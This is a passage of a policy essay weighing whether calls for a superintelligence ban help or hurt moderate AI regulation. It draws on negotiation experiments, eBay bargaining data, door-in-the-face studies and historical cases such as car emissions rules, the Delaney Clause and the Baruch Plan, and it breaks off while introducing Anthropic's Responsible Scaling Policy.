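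The simplest version of that story can't be right, because official work on the net-zero target began before most people had heard of Extinction Rebellion. On October 15, 2018, a week after a United Nations report on limiting warming to 1.5°C, the government asked its official advisers, the Committee on Climate Change, to advise on a date for reaching net zero. Extinction Rebellion launched publicly on October 31. The committee recommended 2050 on May 2, 2019, and the target became law on June 27.

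The protests could still have made the target easier to adopt. They began in London on April 15, between the request for advice and the committee's answer. Over about two weeks, the share of people who named the environment among the country's most important issues rose from roughly 18% to 28%, according to Waging Nonviolence. Energy Monitor reports that YouGov attributed the surge in concern partly to Extinction Rebellion's publicity. School climate strikes were also in the news that spring.

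Even if the protests sped up the law, the 2025 deadline may have had little to do with it. Blocking central London would have attracted attention whatever date the group had chosen. Crediting the deadline would require evidence that ministers or voters found 2050 more acceptable because they had heard 2025 first, and the polling on concern doesn't provide it.

Two other campaigns combined disruption with demands that a government could more easily meet. Extinction Rebellion's Dutch branch blocked the A12 motorway in September 2023 to demand an end to fossil fuel subsidies, and on October 10 the Dutch parliament took a step towards phasing them out. Energy Monitor treats this as a rare case of direct influence on policy. In Britain, Insulate Britain blocked motorways in 2021 to demand better home insulation, and the subject came up much more often in Parliament and the press. Commons Library's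 *The impacts of climate activism* reports researchers' estimate of a 10% chance that this brought forward a package of insulation policies by about a year, which works out at an average gain of about five weeks.

Waging Nonviolence reports that the British protests by Extinction Rebellion and Insulate Britain also led to a policing bill with heavier penalties for nonviolent protest, which could affect moderate groups as well as radical ones.

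## Experiments and market data on extreme opening offers

Unlike survey respondents, Congress and AI companies can block a deal. Negotiation researchers have spent decades measuring what happens when one side opens with an extreme demand and the other can walk away. Most of their evidence comes from price negotiations.

### What an ambitious opening gains and costs

The most recent review, *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025), combined 374 results from 90 studies. On average, people who opened ambitiously got terms 1.14 standard deviations better than people who opened moderately. That is about eight times the effect that radical tactics had on support for moderate groups in Simpson and colleagues' experiments. But ambitious openings also led to more impasses (an effect of 0.42 standard deviations) and left the other side less satisfied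 (0.40).

The gain is probably smaller than it looks. Journals tend to publish studies with clear results, and correcting for this bias cuts the estimate from 1.14 to 0.56 or 0.32, depending on the method. The 0.56 is not clearly different from zero. The gain also leaves out everyone who opened high and got no deal, because those negotiations have no final price. The results on impasses show little sign of publication bias, but there are only 13 of them, all from negotiations over a single issue. Laboratory studies may also understate how often people refuse a deal. Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla (2021) concluded in *Negotiation Impasses* that the tasks researchers use push people towards agreement.

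Petrowsky and colleagues then ran two experiments with just over 1,000 Americans each. In the first, participants played the buyer of a pharmaceutical plant and could pay at most $25 million. The seller opened at $21 million, $26 million, $31 million or $36 million. Higher openings led buyers to offer more, but also to expect the talks to fail.

Anger accounted for 42% of the explained differences in how likely buyers thought a deal was, and finding the seller unpleasant accounted for another 25%. Buyers' awareness of their own limits accounted for less than 1%, even though three of the four opening offers were above what they could pay for the plant. The researchers asked about these feelings after the bargaining, so some participants may have been rationalising. Still, the result suggests that people can refuse a demand because they resent it, as well as because the terms are unacceptable.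 Supporters of the superintelligence ban explain at length why they want it, which might reduce the resentment, but few studies have tested whether giving reasons for an ambitious offer helps.

In *Starting high and ending with nothing*, Schweinsberg, Ku and colleagues (2012) found in two experiments that extreme first offers offend people and cause them to walk away. Powerful and weak negotiators were equally offended, but it was the weak ones who left. This is surprising, because a weak negotiator usually has more to lose if the talks fail.

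If the same is true in Washington, a large AI company might be annoyed by calls for a ban and still negotiate over audits, while a small developer with little influence might give up on the talks. Two experiments are limited evidence for this, and a powerful company could also keep negotiating without conceding anything.

### 26 million negotiations on eBay

Some eBay sellers invite offers below their asking price. A buyer names a price, and the seller can accept it, refuse it or make a counteroffer, for up to three rounds. Unlike most participants in experiments, these buyers and sellers are bargaining over their own money.

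*Understanding the first-offer conundrum* (Schweinsberg et al., 2023) analysed more than 26 million of these negotiations. *Optimizing Counteroffers* (Teichmann, Petrowsky et al., 2025) used the same records and counted 11.8 million sales, so more than half of the negotiations ended without a sale.

Among completed sales, the final price rose linearly with the buyer's opening offer. An offer one percentage point lower went with a final price about 0.8 points lower. On an item listed at $100, a buyer who opened at $60 rather than $80 would pay about $16 less. Final prices were closer to the opening offer than to the asking price, so buyers and sellers on eBay usually don't split the difference, although the bargaining model described earlier assumed they would.

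*Study reveals ideal first offer in negotiations* (2023) reports that lowering an offer from 100% to 90% of the asking price did not increase the risk of failing to reach a deal. The risk rose steadily as offers fell from 90% to 20%, then levelled off below 20%. Offers at simple fractions of the asking price were more likely to succeed than offers close to them, so an offer of $50 on a $100 item was more likely to lead to a deal than an offer of $51.

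The researchers estimated that the best opening offer, balancing price against the risk of losing the deal, averaged 80% of the asking price. It ranged from 33% to 95%, depending on the product, the demand for it and how much the buyer minded losing the deal. So for most products, the best offer was far from the most extreme one.

Because the effect of a lower offer levels off below about 20% of the asking price, a buyer who is already offering $15 for a $100 item risks little more by offering $5. If politics works the same way, the sponsors of a bill that most legislators already dismiss lose few further votes by making it stricter, and they have few to lose in the first place. Teichmann and colleagues found that early offers below about 20% of the asking price accounted for only 0.36% of all deals, though this is partly because few buyers make such offers.

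These records can't show that low offers caused the low prices, because overpriced items probably attract low offers and would sell for less than the asking price anyway. Teichmann and colleagues therefore added an experiment in which 213 people imagined selling a bicycle for $160 and received an offer of either $120 or $80. They then estimated the final price and the chance of a deal. The last two columns below use the average estimates to calculate what each offer would be worth to two imaginary buyers, one who values the bicycle at $150 and another at $200.

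| Buyer's offer | Final price sellers expected | Chance of a deal sellers expected | Average gain if the bicycle is worth $150 to the buyer | Average gain if it is worth $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | $136 | 66% | $9 | $42 |
| $80 | $116 | 41% | $14 | $34 |

The low offer is better for the buyer who doesn't much need the bicycle, but the buyer who values it at $200 would do better to pay the full $160, for a guaranteed gain of $40. Someone who values the bicycle at about $167 would do equally well with either offer. The sellers were guessing and nobody bought anything, but the pattern fits the bargaining model, in which people who badly need a deal should ask for less.

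The experiment also suggests that the eBay records overstate how much a low offer reduces the price. Cutting the offer by $40 lowered the expected price by about $19, or 48 cents for each dollar, compared with about 80 cents on eBay. This comparison is rough because the experiment measured expected prices rather than real ones.

The timing of the offer also mattered. Half of the sellers learned that it came 10 minutes after they listed the bicycle, and the other half that it came two and a half weeks after. Those who had waited longer expected a lower price and put the risk of failure at 41%, compared with 52% for the other group. An AI company might likewise respond differently to the same demand after a serious accident weakened its position.

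Bargaining can also fail when a deal would benefit both sides. In *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, Freyberger and Larsen estimated that for the median eBay product, 37% of negotiations fail even when the buyer values the item more than the seller does. Negotiations over an AI law could fail in the same way, even if both AI companies and their critics would prefer that law to no law.

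### A large request followed by a smaller one

Psychologists have also studied the door-in-the-face technique, in which someone makes a request so large that almost everyone says no, then asks for what they really wanted.

Robert Cialdini and colleagues introduced the door-in-the-face technique in 1975. They asked students at Arizona State University to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours. Of the 24 students who heard only this request, four agreed. Another 24 were first asked to volunteer at a detention center for two hours a week for at least two years. All of them refused, but 12 agreed when they were then asked about the zoo trip. A third group of 24 heard both requests before choosing whether to do either, and six agreed.

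The third group matters for the dispute about the Overton window because it tests whether contrast alone explains the increase. Most of the increase came only when students refused the larger request and the researchers then asked for less. If the zoo trip had merely looked small beside two years of volunteering, hearing about both should have worked almost as well as refusing the larger request. Cialdini attributed the effect to reciprocity, meaning that people treat the smaller request as a concession and feel they should make one in return.

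In *Does social psychology persist over half a century?* (2021), Genschow, Westfal and colleagues repeated the experiment in Germany and found similar rates of agreement. They approached 410 people on the University of Cologne's campus, according to their own account, published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Some people first received a different request about as small as the zoo trip. They agreed to the trip less often than those who had refused the large request, so asking twice was not enough to produce the effect.

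The average effect across all studies is much smaller than in the original study. Two reviews measured it as a correlation, r, where 0 means the technique makes no difference. Both report separate results for whether people agreed to a request and whether they then carried it out.

| Review | Agreeing | Doing it |
|---|---|---|
| Feeley, Anker and Aloe (2012), in *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* | .126 (78 comparisons) | .052, not statistically significant (39 comparisons) |
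| *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) | .14 (89 comparisons) | .08 (53 comparisons) |

The effect size in Cialdini's first experiment works out to about .35. If roughly half of people would say yes anyway, an effect of .14 means about 14 more agreements per 100 people asked, and an effect of .08 means about eight more people who follow through.

Medical Xpress' *Famous 'door-in-the-face' persuasion strategy results in verbal, but not behavioral compliance* (2012) reported, based on the 2012 result, that the technique gets people to promise a donation but not to hand over the money. The later review, however, found a small but reliable effect on what people did, and this effect had grown over time. In both reviews, the technique was better at producing promises than action.

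The gap between agreeing and following through matters for voluntary AI commitments. A company's pledge to admit outside auditors reduces risk only if the auditors get access. If the company signed mainly to seem reasonable after rejecting a pause, it may have little reason to follow through once attention moves elsewhere. A law with penalties depends less on goodwill. Legislators agree to a bill by voting for it, so for them the gap applies mainly to promises to support a bill later.

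The 50-year review also found that the technique produced more agreement when few people would have said yes to the smaller request alone. It may therefore add few signatures to a pledge that most large developers would sign anyway, and more to one they would otherwise resist.

### When someone else makes the smaller request

If reciprocity explains the effect, it should appear only when the same person makes both requests and the listener sees the second as a concession. Cialdini's team tested this in a second experiment. When the same person made both requests, just over half of the students agreed to the smaller one. Only about one in ten agreed when a different person made the smaller request, compared with almost a third of those who heard the smaller request alone.

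*To comply or not comply* (1975) reports a similar result with two organisations. One public service organisation first asked 32 people to answer 50 questions, a request the researchers had made long enough to guarantee refusal. A different one then asked them to answer 30. Of these people, 21.9% agreed, compared with 33.3% of people who had received no earlier request. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that one organisation's large request makes people more likely to agree to another's smaller one.

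AI policy looks more like these two experiments than like the original, because the ban and the FRONTIER Act have different sponsors. A legislator who rejects the ban has received no concession from the FRONTIER Act's sponsors and so owes them none. The order also differs from the original experiment, since the FRONTIER Act came before the ban, although campaigners had called for a pause long before either.

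Sanders could meet the conditions himself by offering to drop the ban in return for a licensing law. Legislators would then see a concession from the person they had refused. But he would have to give up the ban publicly, which would damage his credibility in the way Schelling described. A coalition that openly backed both a ban and an audit law might also count as one person asking twice, but its moderates would no longer benefit from the contrast with radicals.

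Another explanation of the technique is more favorable to campaigners. Feeley and colleagues argue that people agree to the second request because they feel a responsibility to help, and found that the technique works for prosocial causes. Someone who felt guilty about rejecting a ban might then support audits no matter who proposed them. The experiments with two requesters are evidence against this, but they were small and are more than 50 years old, and the smaller requests would have taken a couple of hours at most. Nobody has tested whether legislators feel guilty about rejecting a proposal, and a legislator who thinks a ban would be a disaster probably wouldn't feel guilty about rejecting it.

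*To comply or not comply* also tested the opposite approach, starting with a small request. Among people who had received one, 51.9% then agreed to the 30 questions, even though that request came from a different organisation. This result favours plans such as Leicht's, which start with transparency rules and add stricter ones later.

### From haggling over a price to passing a law

On eBay, one refusal ends the negotiation. A federal bill usually needs approval from a committee, the House, the Senate and the president. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 90% chance of agreeing, and that an extreme opening demand cuts each chance to 80%. If their decisions were independent, the chance that all four agree would fall from 66% to 41%, so even a little offence at each stage adds up. But a legislature can outvote members who take offence, so a senator who walks away from the talks stops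 a bill only if the majority needs that senator's vote.

Laws also cover many issues at once. In Petrowsky and colleagues' review, the benefit from first offers was 1.17 standard deviations in negotiations over one issue, 0.35 for two issues and 0.71 for three or more. With several issues, people can trade one against another, and the opening number matters less. An extreme demand in a bill with dozens of provisions may therefore gain less than the headline figures suggest. We don't know whether such a demand also causes fewer impasses, because the review had no data on impasses in multi-issue negotiations.

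Research on first offers probably applies best to the numbers in an AI bill, such as the size of a fine, once both sides want some kind of law. They can then settle anywhere between their two figures, as a buyer and a seller can with a price. A dispute over whether anyone should build superintelligence at all has no obvious midpoint. Someone who believes superintelligence could kill everyone may be as offended by an offer of compromise as a seller is by a low bid.

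Finally, most buyers and sellers never meet again, while legislators and lobbyists deal with one another for years. Of the 374 results in the review, 357 came from one-time dealings. One of the few findings on longer relationships comes from Maaravi, Pazy and Ganzach, who found that extreme openings made sellers less willing to deal with the same buyer again. *Buyers, Maybe Moving Second Is Not That Bad After All* adds that in the markets those researchers studied, people who opened with extreme offers earned less overall, because their negotiations took longer and failed more often. Legislators do have one advantage over these traders, because a failed bill can come back in the next Congress with a different opening demand.

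## Standards set beyond reach in environmental law, food safety and arms control

A bargaining experiment ends when the two sides agree or walk away, so it can't show what happens to the risk afterwards. Six cases in which governments wrote an unattainable standard into law, or negotiated over one for years, have lasted long enough to show whether the risk fell. Three are American laws on cars, drinking water and food. The other three are international: the first plan to control atomic weapons, the talks on banning nuclear tests, and the goal of limiting global warming to 1.5°C.

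### Car emissions

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel by 1975, according to EBSCO's *Automakers Introduce the Catalytic Converter*. A similar cut in nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, was due a year later. Senator Howard Baker, a Republican, insisted on cuts faster than existing technology allowed to force companies to innovate, National Geographic reports. The government could fine a company up to $10,000 for each car that broke the rules, and citizens could sue the government if it failed to do its job.

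No carmaker could meet the Clean Air Act's new emissions limits in 1970. The manufacturers' association told a Senate subcommittee that companies would have to shut down, and Lee Iacocca of Ford called the bill a threat to the entire American economy. These statements come from the Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970*, an advocacy site's collection of industry warnings, which is bound to be selective.

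Cleaner cars were out of reach in 1970 partly because carmakers had chosen not to develop them. By the late 1950s the engineer Eugene Houdry had invented a rudimentary catalytic converter, a device that turns exhaust gases into less harmful ones. According to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*, carmakers then kept such technology off the market for years, in what the government called a conspiracy, and eventually settled an antitrust case.

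The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) refused to extend the deadlines in 1972, but a federal appeals court told it to reconsider. In 1973 the agency gave the companies another year and set weaker interim limits. After more delays, Congress in 1977 postponed the limit on unburned fuel to 1980 and the limit on carbon monoxide to 1981. It also loosened the original nitrogen oxides target from 0.4 grams per mile to 1 gram, to be met by 1981.

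Even the interim limits were strict enough that most 1975 models had catalytic converters. According to Environmental Protection's *Converting the masses* (1999), converters could also break down nitrogen oxides by 1981, and the cars of 1999 were 97% cleaner than those of 1970. Lead ruins a converter, so refiners also had to supply unleaded gasoline. As the EPA phased out leaded fuel, lead in the air fell by 94% between 1980 and 1999, by the agency's own figures.

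The U.S. limit on nitrogen oxides from cars fell from 3.1 grams per mile in 1975 to 0.07 in 2004 (Johnson 2016, *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*). The 2004 limit is less than a fifth of the target Congress abandoned in 1977. Total pollution fell less steeply than the limit, because Americans drove more than twice as many miles in 1999 as in 1970.

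Johnson thinks carmakers would probably not have tackled emissions without regulation. It is harder to know whether the target had to be 90%, since weaker limits were enough to put catalytic converters on cars in 1975. But the 90% target would take effect automatically, so the companies had to ask for every delay and produce evidence that they needed it.

The Act also set limits on emissions and let companies decide how to meet them. Honda designed an engine that met the 1975 limits without a converter, which made it harder for American carmakers to call those limits impossible. But companies can cheat on the tests used to judge cars. Johnson mentions Volkswagen, whose diesel cars much later used software that switched on the full nitrogen oxide controls only under test conditions.

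The comparison with AI depends on whether developers have anything like Houdry's catalytic converter, a crude device that already worked and that carmakers could improve. A law requiring models to follow their specifications perfectly would give developers a deadline, but nobody has even a crude method of achieving this for them to improve.

### Drinking water

Under the Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974, the EPA sets a health goal and an enforceable limit for most contaminants. The goal is the level at which the agency expects no harm, with a margin of safety, and water suppliers do not have to meet it. For substances that may cause cancer at any dose, the goal is usually zero. The EPA must set the limit as close to the goal as is feasible, taking cost into account. Since 1996 the agency has been able to choose a looser limit if the benefits of the strictest feasible one would not justify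 its costs.

The old limit for arsenic in drinking water, set in 1942, was 50 micrograms per litre. In January 2001 the EPA set a health goal of zero. It judged that large water systems could feasibly reach 3 micrograms, but that the benefits would not justify the costs, so it set the enforceable limit at 10. The agency expected this limit to cost about $200 million a year and prevent roughly 20 to 30 deaths a year from bladder and lung cancer. President George W. Bush's administration suspended the rule for review, then kept the limit of 10, and water suppliers had to comply by January 2006.

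Arsenic in drinking water is a clear case of an unattainable benchmark built into law. The goal is zero because water at the legal limit may still carry some risk, but the goal does not require any town to shut off its supply. When the EPA chose between limits of 3 and 10 micrograms per liter, it compared costs and deaths, as Sen would have recommended, rather than how close each limit was to zero.

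The goal also doesn't automatically make the limit stricter. The EPA has to review its drinking water limits every six years, yet the national limit for arsenic stayed at 10 parts per billion while New Jersey and New Hampshire lowered their limits to 5. Some AI companies have made two-level commitments that look similar, but the companies set both levels themselves.

### The Delaney Clause

In 1958 Congress declared that no food additive could count as safe if it caused cancer in people or animals. The rule became known as the Delaney Clause, after Representative James Delaney of New York. Congress extended it to color additives in 1960 and to animal drugs in 1968 (Turner, *Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated*, 1998).

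An absolute ban was easier to comply with in 1958, because chemists could detect only about 50 parts per million of a substance. Within about two decades they could detect parts per trillion, so they began finding traces in food that had seemed clean. Tests also identified many more carcinogens. By the cosmetics industry's count, the number of known human carcinogens rose from four in 1958 to 37 by 1978, when more than 500 substances were also known to cause cancer in animals.

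The rule had a reasonable scientific basis at the time. Arthur Flemming, the health secretary, told Congress in 1960 that nobody knew how to establish a safe dose of any cancer-causing substance. He promised to ask for more flexibility once scientists learned how. Some legislators also thought the country could easily do without a few bright dyes.

Regulators found several ways around the clause:

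- They allowed pesticide residues in processed food as long as the concentration stayed within the amount allowed on the raw crop.
- They approved a green dye that contained traces of a carcinogen, because the dye as a whole had not caused cancer in test animals.
- They kept older dyes on a provisional list while testing continued. Congress had allowed two and a half years for this in 1960, plus extensions, and three dyes were still on the list in 1987.
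- They could keep using older tests for residues of animal drugs. A Justice Department opinion, *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection*, concluded that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not have to switch to the best available method.

In 1986 the FDA approved two cosmetic dyes that it admitted caused cancer in animals. A scientific panel put the lifetime cancer risk at no more than one in nine million for one dye and one in 19 billion for the other. The consumer group Public Citizen sued. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit agreed that the risks were trivial but ruled, "with some reluctance", that the Delaney Clause made no exception for them.

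The court also explained how the clause could make people less safe. A company barred from using a dye with a one-in-20-million risk of cancer might switch to one with a one-in-10-million risk of some other harm, which the law treated more flexibly. As the theorem of the second best would suggest, being perfectly strict about one danger doesn't necessarily make people safer when the rules for others are loose.

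The EPA had a similar problem with pesticides. Resources' *Resolving the Delaney Paradox* explains that the agency felt unable to approve newer pesticides that were probably safer but might cause cancer, while older and more dangerous ones stayed on the market. It had approved the older ones before anyone knew they were carcinogens, and could remove them only by proving an unreasonable risk. In 1988 the EPA announced that it would allow negligible cancer risks, and environmental groups sued. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the EPA could not allow four cancer-causing pesticides as food additives, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Les v. Reilly* (1992). The agency then prepared to cancel the food uses of every pesticide that left residues known to cause cancer in animals, including the fungicides that strawberry growers relied on.

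Congress acted before that happened. In 1996 the House voted 417 to 0 for a law that exempted pesticide residues from the clause. The replacement standard, according to EPA's *Highlights of the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996*, was "a reasonable certainty of no harm", which a congressional report interpreted as a lifetime cancer risk of no more than one in a million. The law also added a tenfold safety margin for infants and children unless evidence showed they didn't need it.

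Many newspapers called this a repeal of the Delaney Clause. Turner objects that it repealed only one application and the clause had never banned every trace of pesticide in processed food. The rest of the clause remains in force. The FDA used it in January 2025 to ban Red Dye No. 3 from food, according to *Reforming Food, Drug, and Nutraceutical Regulations to Improve Public Health*. That dye was one of the three still on the provisional list in 1987. *Myrcene*, a review of the compound, reports that the agency also withdrew its approval of a synthetic flavouring while saying that it posed no risk to the public.

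The clause gave its supporters something to trade in 1996. Resources reports that the safety margin for infants was said to be a concession in return for exempting pesticides from it. *Two Decades of Enhancing Children's Environmental Health Protection* also calls the law a compromise between protecting children and relieving industry. In the bargaining model described earlier, advocates can ask for more when a stalemate hurts their opponents. After the 1992 ruling, farmers and manufacturers would have lost many of their pesticides in a stalemate. The superintelligence ban puts no such pressure on AI companies, because it isn't law and they can carry on if Congress does nothing.

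The gain may have been modest. According to Resources, the extra margin probably has little scientific basis and was a symbolic victory. Some activists opposed the trade altogether. Turner quotes the Vermont group Food and Water as arguing that "'No Cancer' is always a better rallying cry than 'A Little Bit of Cancer.'"

### Mendeloff's argument about strict rules

The policy scholar John Mendeloff described another drawback of strict standards in his 1988 book *The Dilemma of Toxic Substance Regulation*. He argued that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which limits workers' exposure to dangerous chemicals, regulated too few substances because it regulated each one so strictly. A very strict limit is expensive to meet, so companies fight it in court. The agency then needs more evidence and time for every rule, which leaves little time for other chemicals. Mendeloff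 thought that milder limits on many more substances would protect workers better.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose ten chemicals are equally dangerous, and in a decade OSHA can issue either two strict rules that each remove 90% of one chemical's risk or five milder rules that each remove 60%. The strict rules would remove 18% of the total risk, and the milder ones 30%. The two approaches would tie if OSHA could issue only three milder rules. The strict approach would be better if OSHA could issue only two milder rules, or if one chemical posed most of the danger.

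Benzene, a solvent that can cause leukaemia, fits the argument. In 1978 OSHA cut the workplace exposure limit from 10 parts per million to 1. Industry sued, and in 1980 the Supreme Court struck down the new limit because OSHA had not shown a significant risk at the old one. OSHA did not reinstate the limit of 1 until 1987. Workers might have been safer in those nine years under a limit of 3 or 4, if industry had accepted it.

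But milder rules can fail too. In 1989 OSHA issued one rule limiting exposure to 428 substances, with many of the limits based on levels that industrial hygienists already recommended. Both industry and unions challenged the rule, and in 1992 a court threw it out because the agency had not justified each limit separately. So strictness was not the only thing slowing OSHA down. In AI policy, Mendeloff's argument supports covering more developers and more kinds of risk with moderate rules, but only if courts and legislatures let moderate rules through faster than strict ones.

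### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, less than a year after dropping atomic bombs on Japan, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. Bernard Baruch, the US representative to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, presented the plan. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities. Violators would face swift punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only at the end of the process, whereas the Soviet Union would have to reveal its resources at the start.

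Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied this episode for lessons about technologies such as AI. They conclude that any one of several obstacles would have been enough to stop the plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where to bomb Soviet facilities. Stalin was determined to build a bomb in any case. By mid-1946 the American government had also lost whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating only for propaganda.

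The Soviet Union countered with an equally unacceptable proposal that the United States destroy its bombs within three months. In December, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. The two countries' arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

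Critics of unattainable demands can point to Baruch's stand on the veto. The veto hardly mattered, because the only real response to a serious violation was the threat of war, which no vote could prevent. Baruch still insisted so strongly on abolishing it that he left himself little room to compromise, which is the danger Schelling saw in committing to a demand in public. However, Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have changed the outcome, so the plan's ambition probably didn't prevent a more modest agreement.

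Supporters can point out that the Baruch Plan, which would normally have seemed naive, became official American policy. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this to the shock of a new technology and to a sense, after a terrible war, that ordinary politics had failed. A serious AI accident could have a similar effect. But the shock of nuclear weapons also made violent ideas more respectable. Some generals and journalists called for a preventive war, and in 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to bomb the Soviet Union's atomic facilities unless it accepted the plan.

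The United Nations dissolved its commission in 1952, and a much weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, followed in 1957. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post partly about AI, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than giving one powerful body a monopoly. Los Alamos National Laboratory sees the Baruch Plan's legacy in later nuclear safeguards. The plan may have supplied some of the ideas, but too much happened in the 11 years between the plan and the agency to say that it made the agency easier to create.

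Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case and that AI differs from nuclear weapons in many ways. Private companies develop AI, it is already widespread in the economy, and its dangers are less visible than the destruction of a city. In 2021, they also thought that AI had lower barriers to entry and would be harder to monitor. Both points are less true of frontier models now, because training one may take tens of thousands of chips from a handful of factories, although a trained model is still much easier to copy than a bomb.

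### The nuclear test ban

In the talks on nuclear testing, negotiators gave up an unattainable demand and adopted part of it. In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Countries could detect explosions in the air from a distance, but they could not always distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted to send inspectors to Soviet territory. By early 1963 it was asking for seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union was offering no more than three.

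In the summer of 1963, after less than two weeks of talks in Moscow, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Fallout declined, although France and China did not sign and continued atmospheric tests, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The signatories kept developing new weapons by testing them underground, and the United States carried out most of its more than 1,000 tests after the treaty. Countries agreed on a complete ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force.

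Both sides of the argument about AI can use this history. The demand for a complete ban kept governments talking for five years, and the partial ban greatly reduced fallout, which was a real danger. But fallout was also what had frightened the public most. Once it declined, the pressure to end testing declined too, and governments did not agree on a complete ban for another 33 years. An AI law that prevented visible accidents might similarly weaken public demand for rules about less visible risks.

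*The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) notes that after the Baruch Plan failed, governments eventually agreed to test bans and rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. These agreements dealt with specific activities that governments could monitor, while the Baruch Plan had tried to cover them all at once.

### The 1.5°C goal

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, countries promised to keep global warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The main source of the lower limit was small island states, which feared that rising seas would make them uninhabitable. They had campaigned for it since before the failed 2009 Copenhagen summit, when most large countries favoured 2°C. In Paris, Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, helped build a coalition of rich and poor countries that supported including it.

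The world had already warmed by about 1°C, and the policies and pledges of the time pointed to at least 3°C by 2100. The agreement lets each country set its own emissions target, and no one can punish a country that misses it.

The goal's first clear effect was on research. Governments asked the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, to study 1.5°C, which scientists had examined much less than 2°C. Its 2018 report found that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require cutting global carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reaching net zero around 2050. Many countries then adopted net zero by 2050 as a national target. Britain, which had previously aimed for an 80% cut, asked its advisers for a net-zero date within a week or so of the report. Britain's net-zero law is therefore easier to trace to the 1.5°C goal than to Extinction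 Rebellion's demand for net zero by 2025.

The Paris Agreement's goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C is becoming unattainable. In 2024 the average global temperature was more than 1.5°C above the level of the late 1800s, a first for a calendar year. The goal refers to an average over decades, which is slightly lower, but the United Nations Environment Programme said in late 2025 that the world would very likely pass 1.5°C within a decade. It projected warming of about 2.8°C this century under existing policies, or 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries kept all their pledges.

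Those projections are better than the ones from 2015, though much of the improvement may be due to cheaper solar panels and batteries. The national targets may also achieve less than promised, since a government can announce net zero for 2050 and leave most of the work to its successors.

### What the successful cases had in common

The clearest successes are the laws on cars and drinking water. Both had deadlines, someone to enforce them, a plausible technical path, and a separate limit that companies could meet. The other four cases lacked at least one of these.

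| Case | Deadline | Enforcer | Technical path | Separate feasible limit | What happened to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car emissions | Yes, but extended | EPA, courts and citizens' lawsuits | An early converter | Interim limits during the delays | Large fall in pollution per mile |
| Arsenic in drinking water | Yes, for the enforceable limit | EPA and states | Existing water treatment | 10 micrograms, beside a goal of zero | Fell, but not to zero |
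| Delaney Clause | Applied at once | Regulators, and courts after lawsuits | None for removing every trace | None in the clause itself | Mixed, with some safer products kept out |
| Baruch Plan | Stages, without firm dates | None that both sides accepted | No inspections that both sides accepted | None | Arms race |
| Complete test ban | None | None that both sides accepted | Detection worked above ground but not reliably below | The partial ban of 1963 | Fallout fell, weapons development continued |
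| 1.5°C | None for the temperature itself | None | Clean energy, at first expensive | "Well below" 2°C, and national targets | Projected warming fell, but the goal is likely to be missed |

The superintelligence ban and the FRONTIER Act could work like the two numbers in drinking-water law, with the ban as the goal and audits as the enforceable limit. But the water law requires the EPA to set the limit as close to the goal as feasible. No law would require Congress to tighten audits until they approached a ban, and many supporters of audits don't want one.

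The cases also differ in how well they match the question about the ban. Congress had already adopted the strict standard in the three American laws, so those cases show what happens when a government tries to enforce or work around one. Only the Baruch Plan and the complete test ban were demands that the other side could refuse. A more moderate agreement quickly followed only one of them, and its parties were the same governments that had been discussing the stronger version. Neither case shows what happens when one group demands a ban and a different group proposes audits.

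It is easy to choose cases that fit a conclusion. A supporter of strict AI rules can cite catalytic converters, and an opponent can cite the dye with a one-in-19-billion risk. The four conditions have the same weakness because they come from cases whose results were already known, and six cases are too few to test them.

In 1990 California required large carmakers to make 2% of their sales there emission-free by 1998, rising to 10% by 2003. Electric cars already existed, and the mandate had a deadline and a powerful regulator behind it. But batteries were not good enough, and in 1996 the state dropped the early quotas. Electric cars began to sell in large numbers there only in the 2010s. Someone could call the mandate a failure because it missed its deadline, or a success because it kept companies working on the technology. For a fairer test of such mandates, researchers would list all the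 laws that demanded more than companies could deliver before looking at how any of them turned out.

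## Safety standards that AI companies cannot yet meet

AI companies write most of their own safety standards. When a company cannot meet a standard it wrote, it can improve its practice or lower the standard. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has done both, and it has published a record of the changes to its main safety policy since 2023.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 as a voluntary plan for preventing catastrophes, such as a model directly causing thousands of deaths (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic modelled its AI safety levels (ASLs) loosely on laboratory rules for handling dangerous germs. Its models at the time were at ASL-2. ASL-3 would apply to a model that made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely or showed early signs of being able to copy itself. Anthropic left the definition of ASL-4 for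 later.

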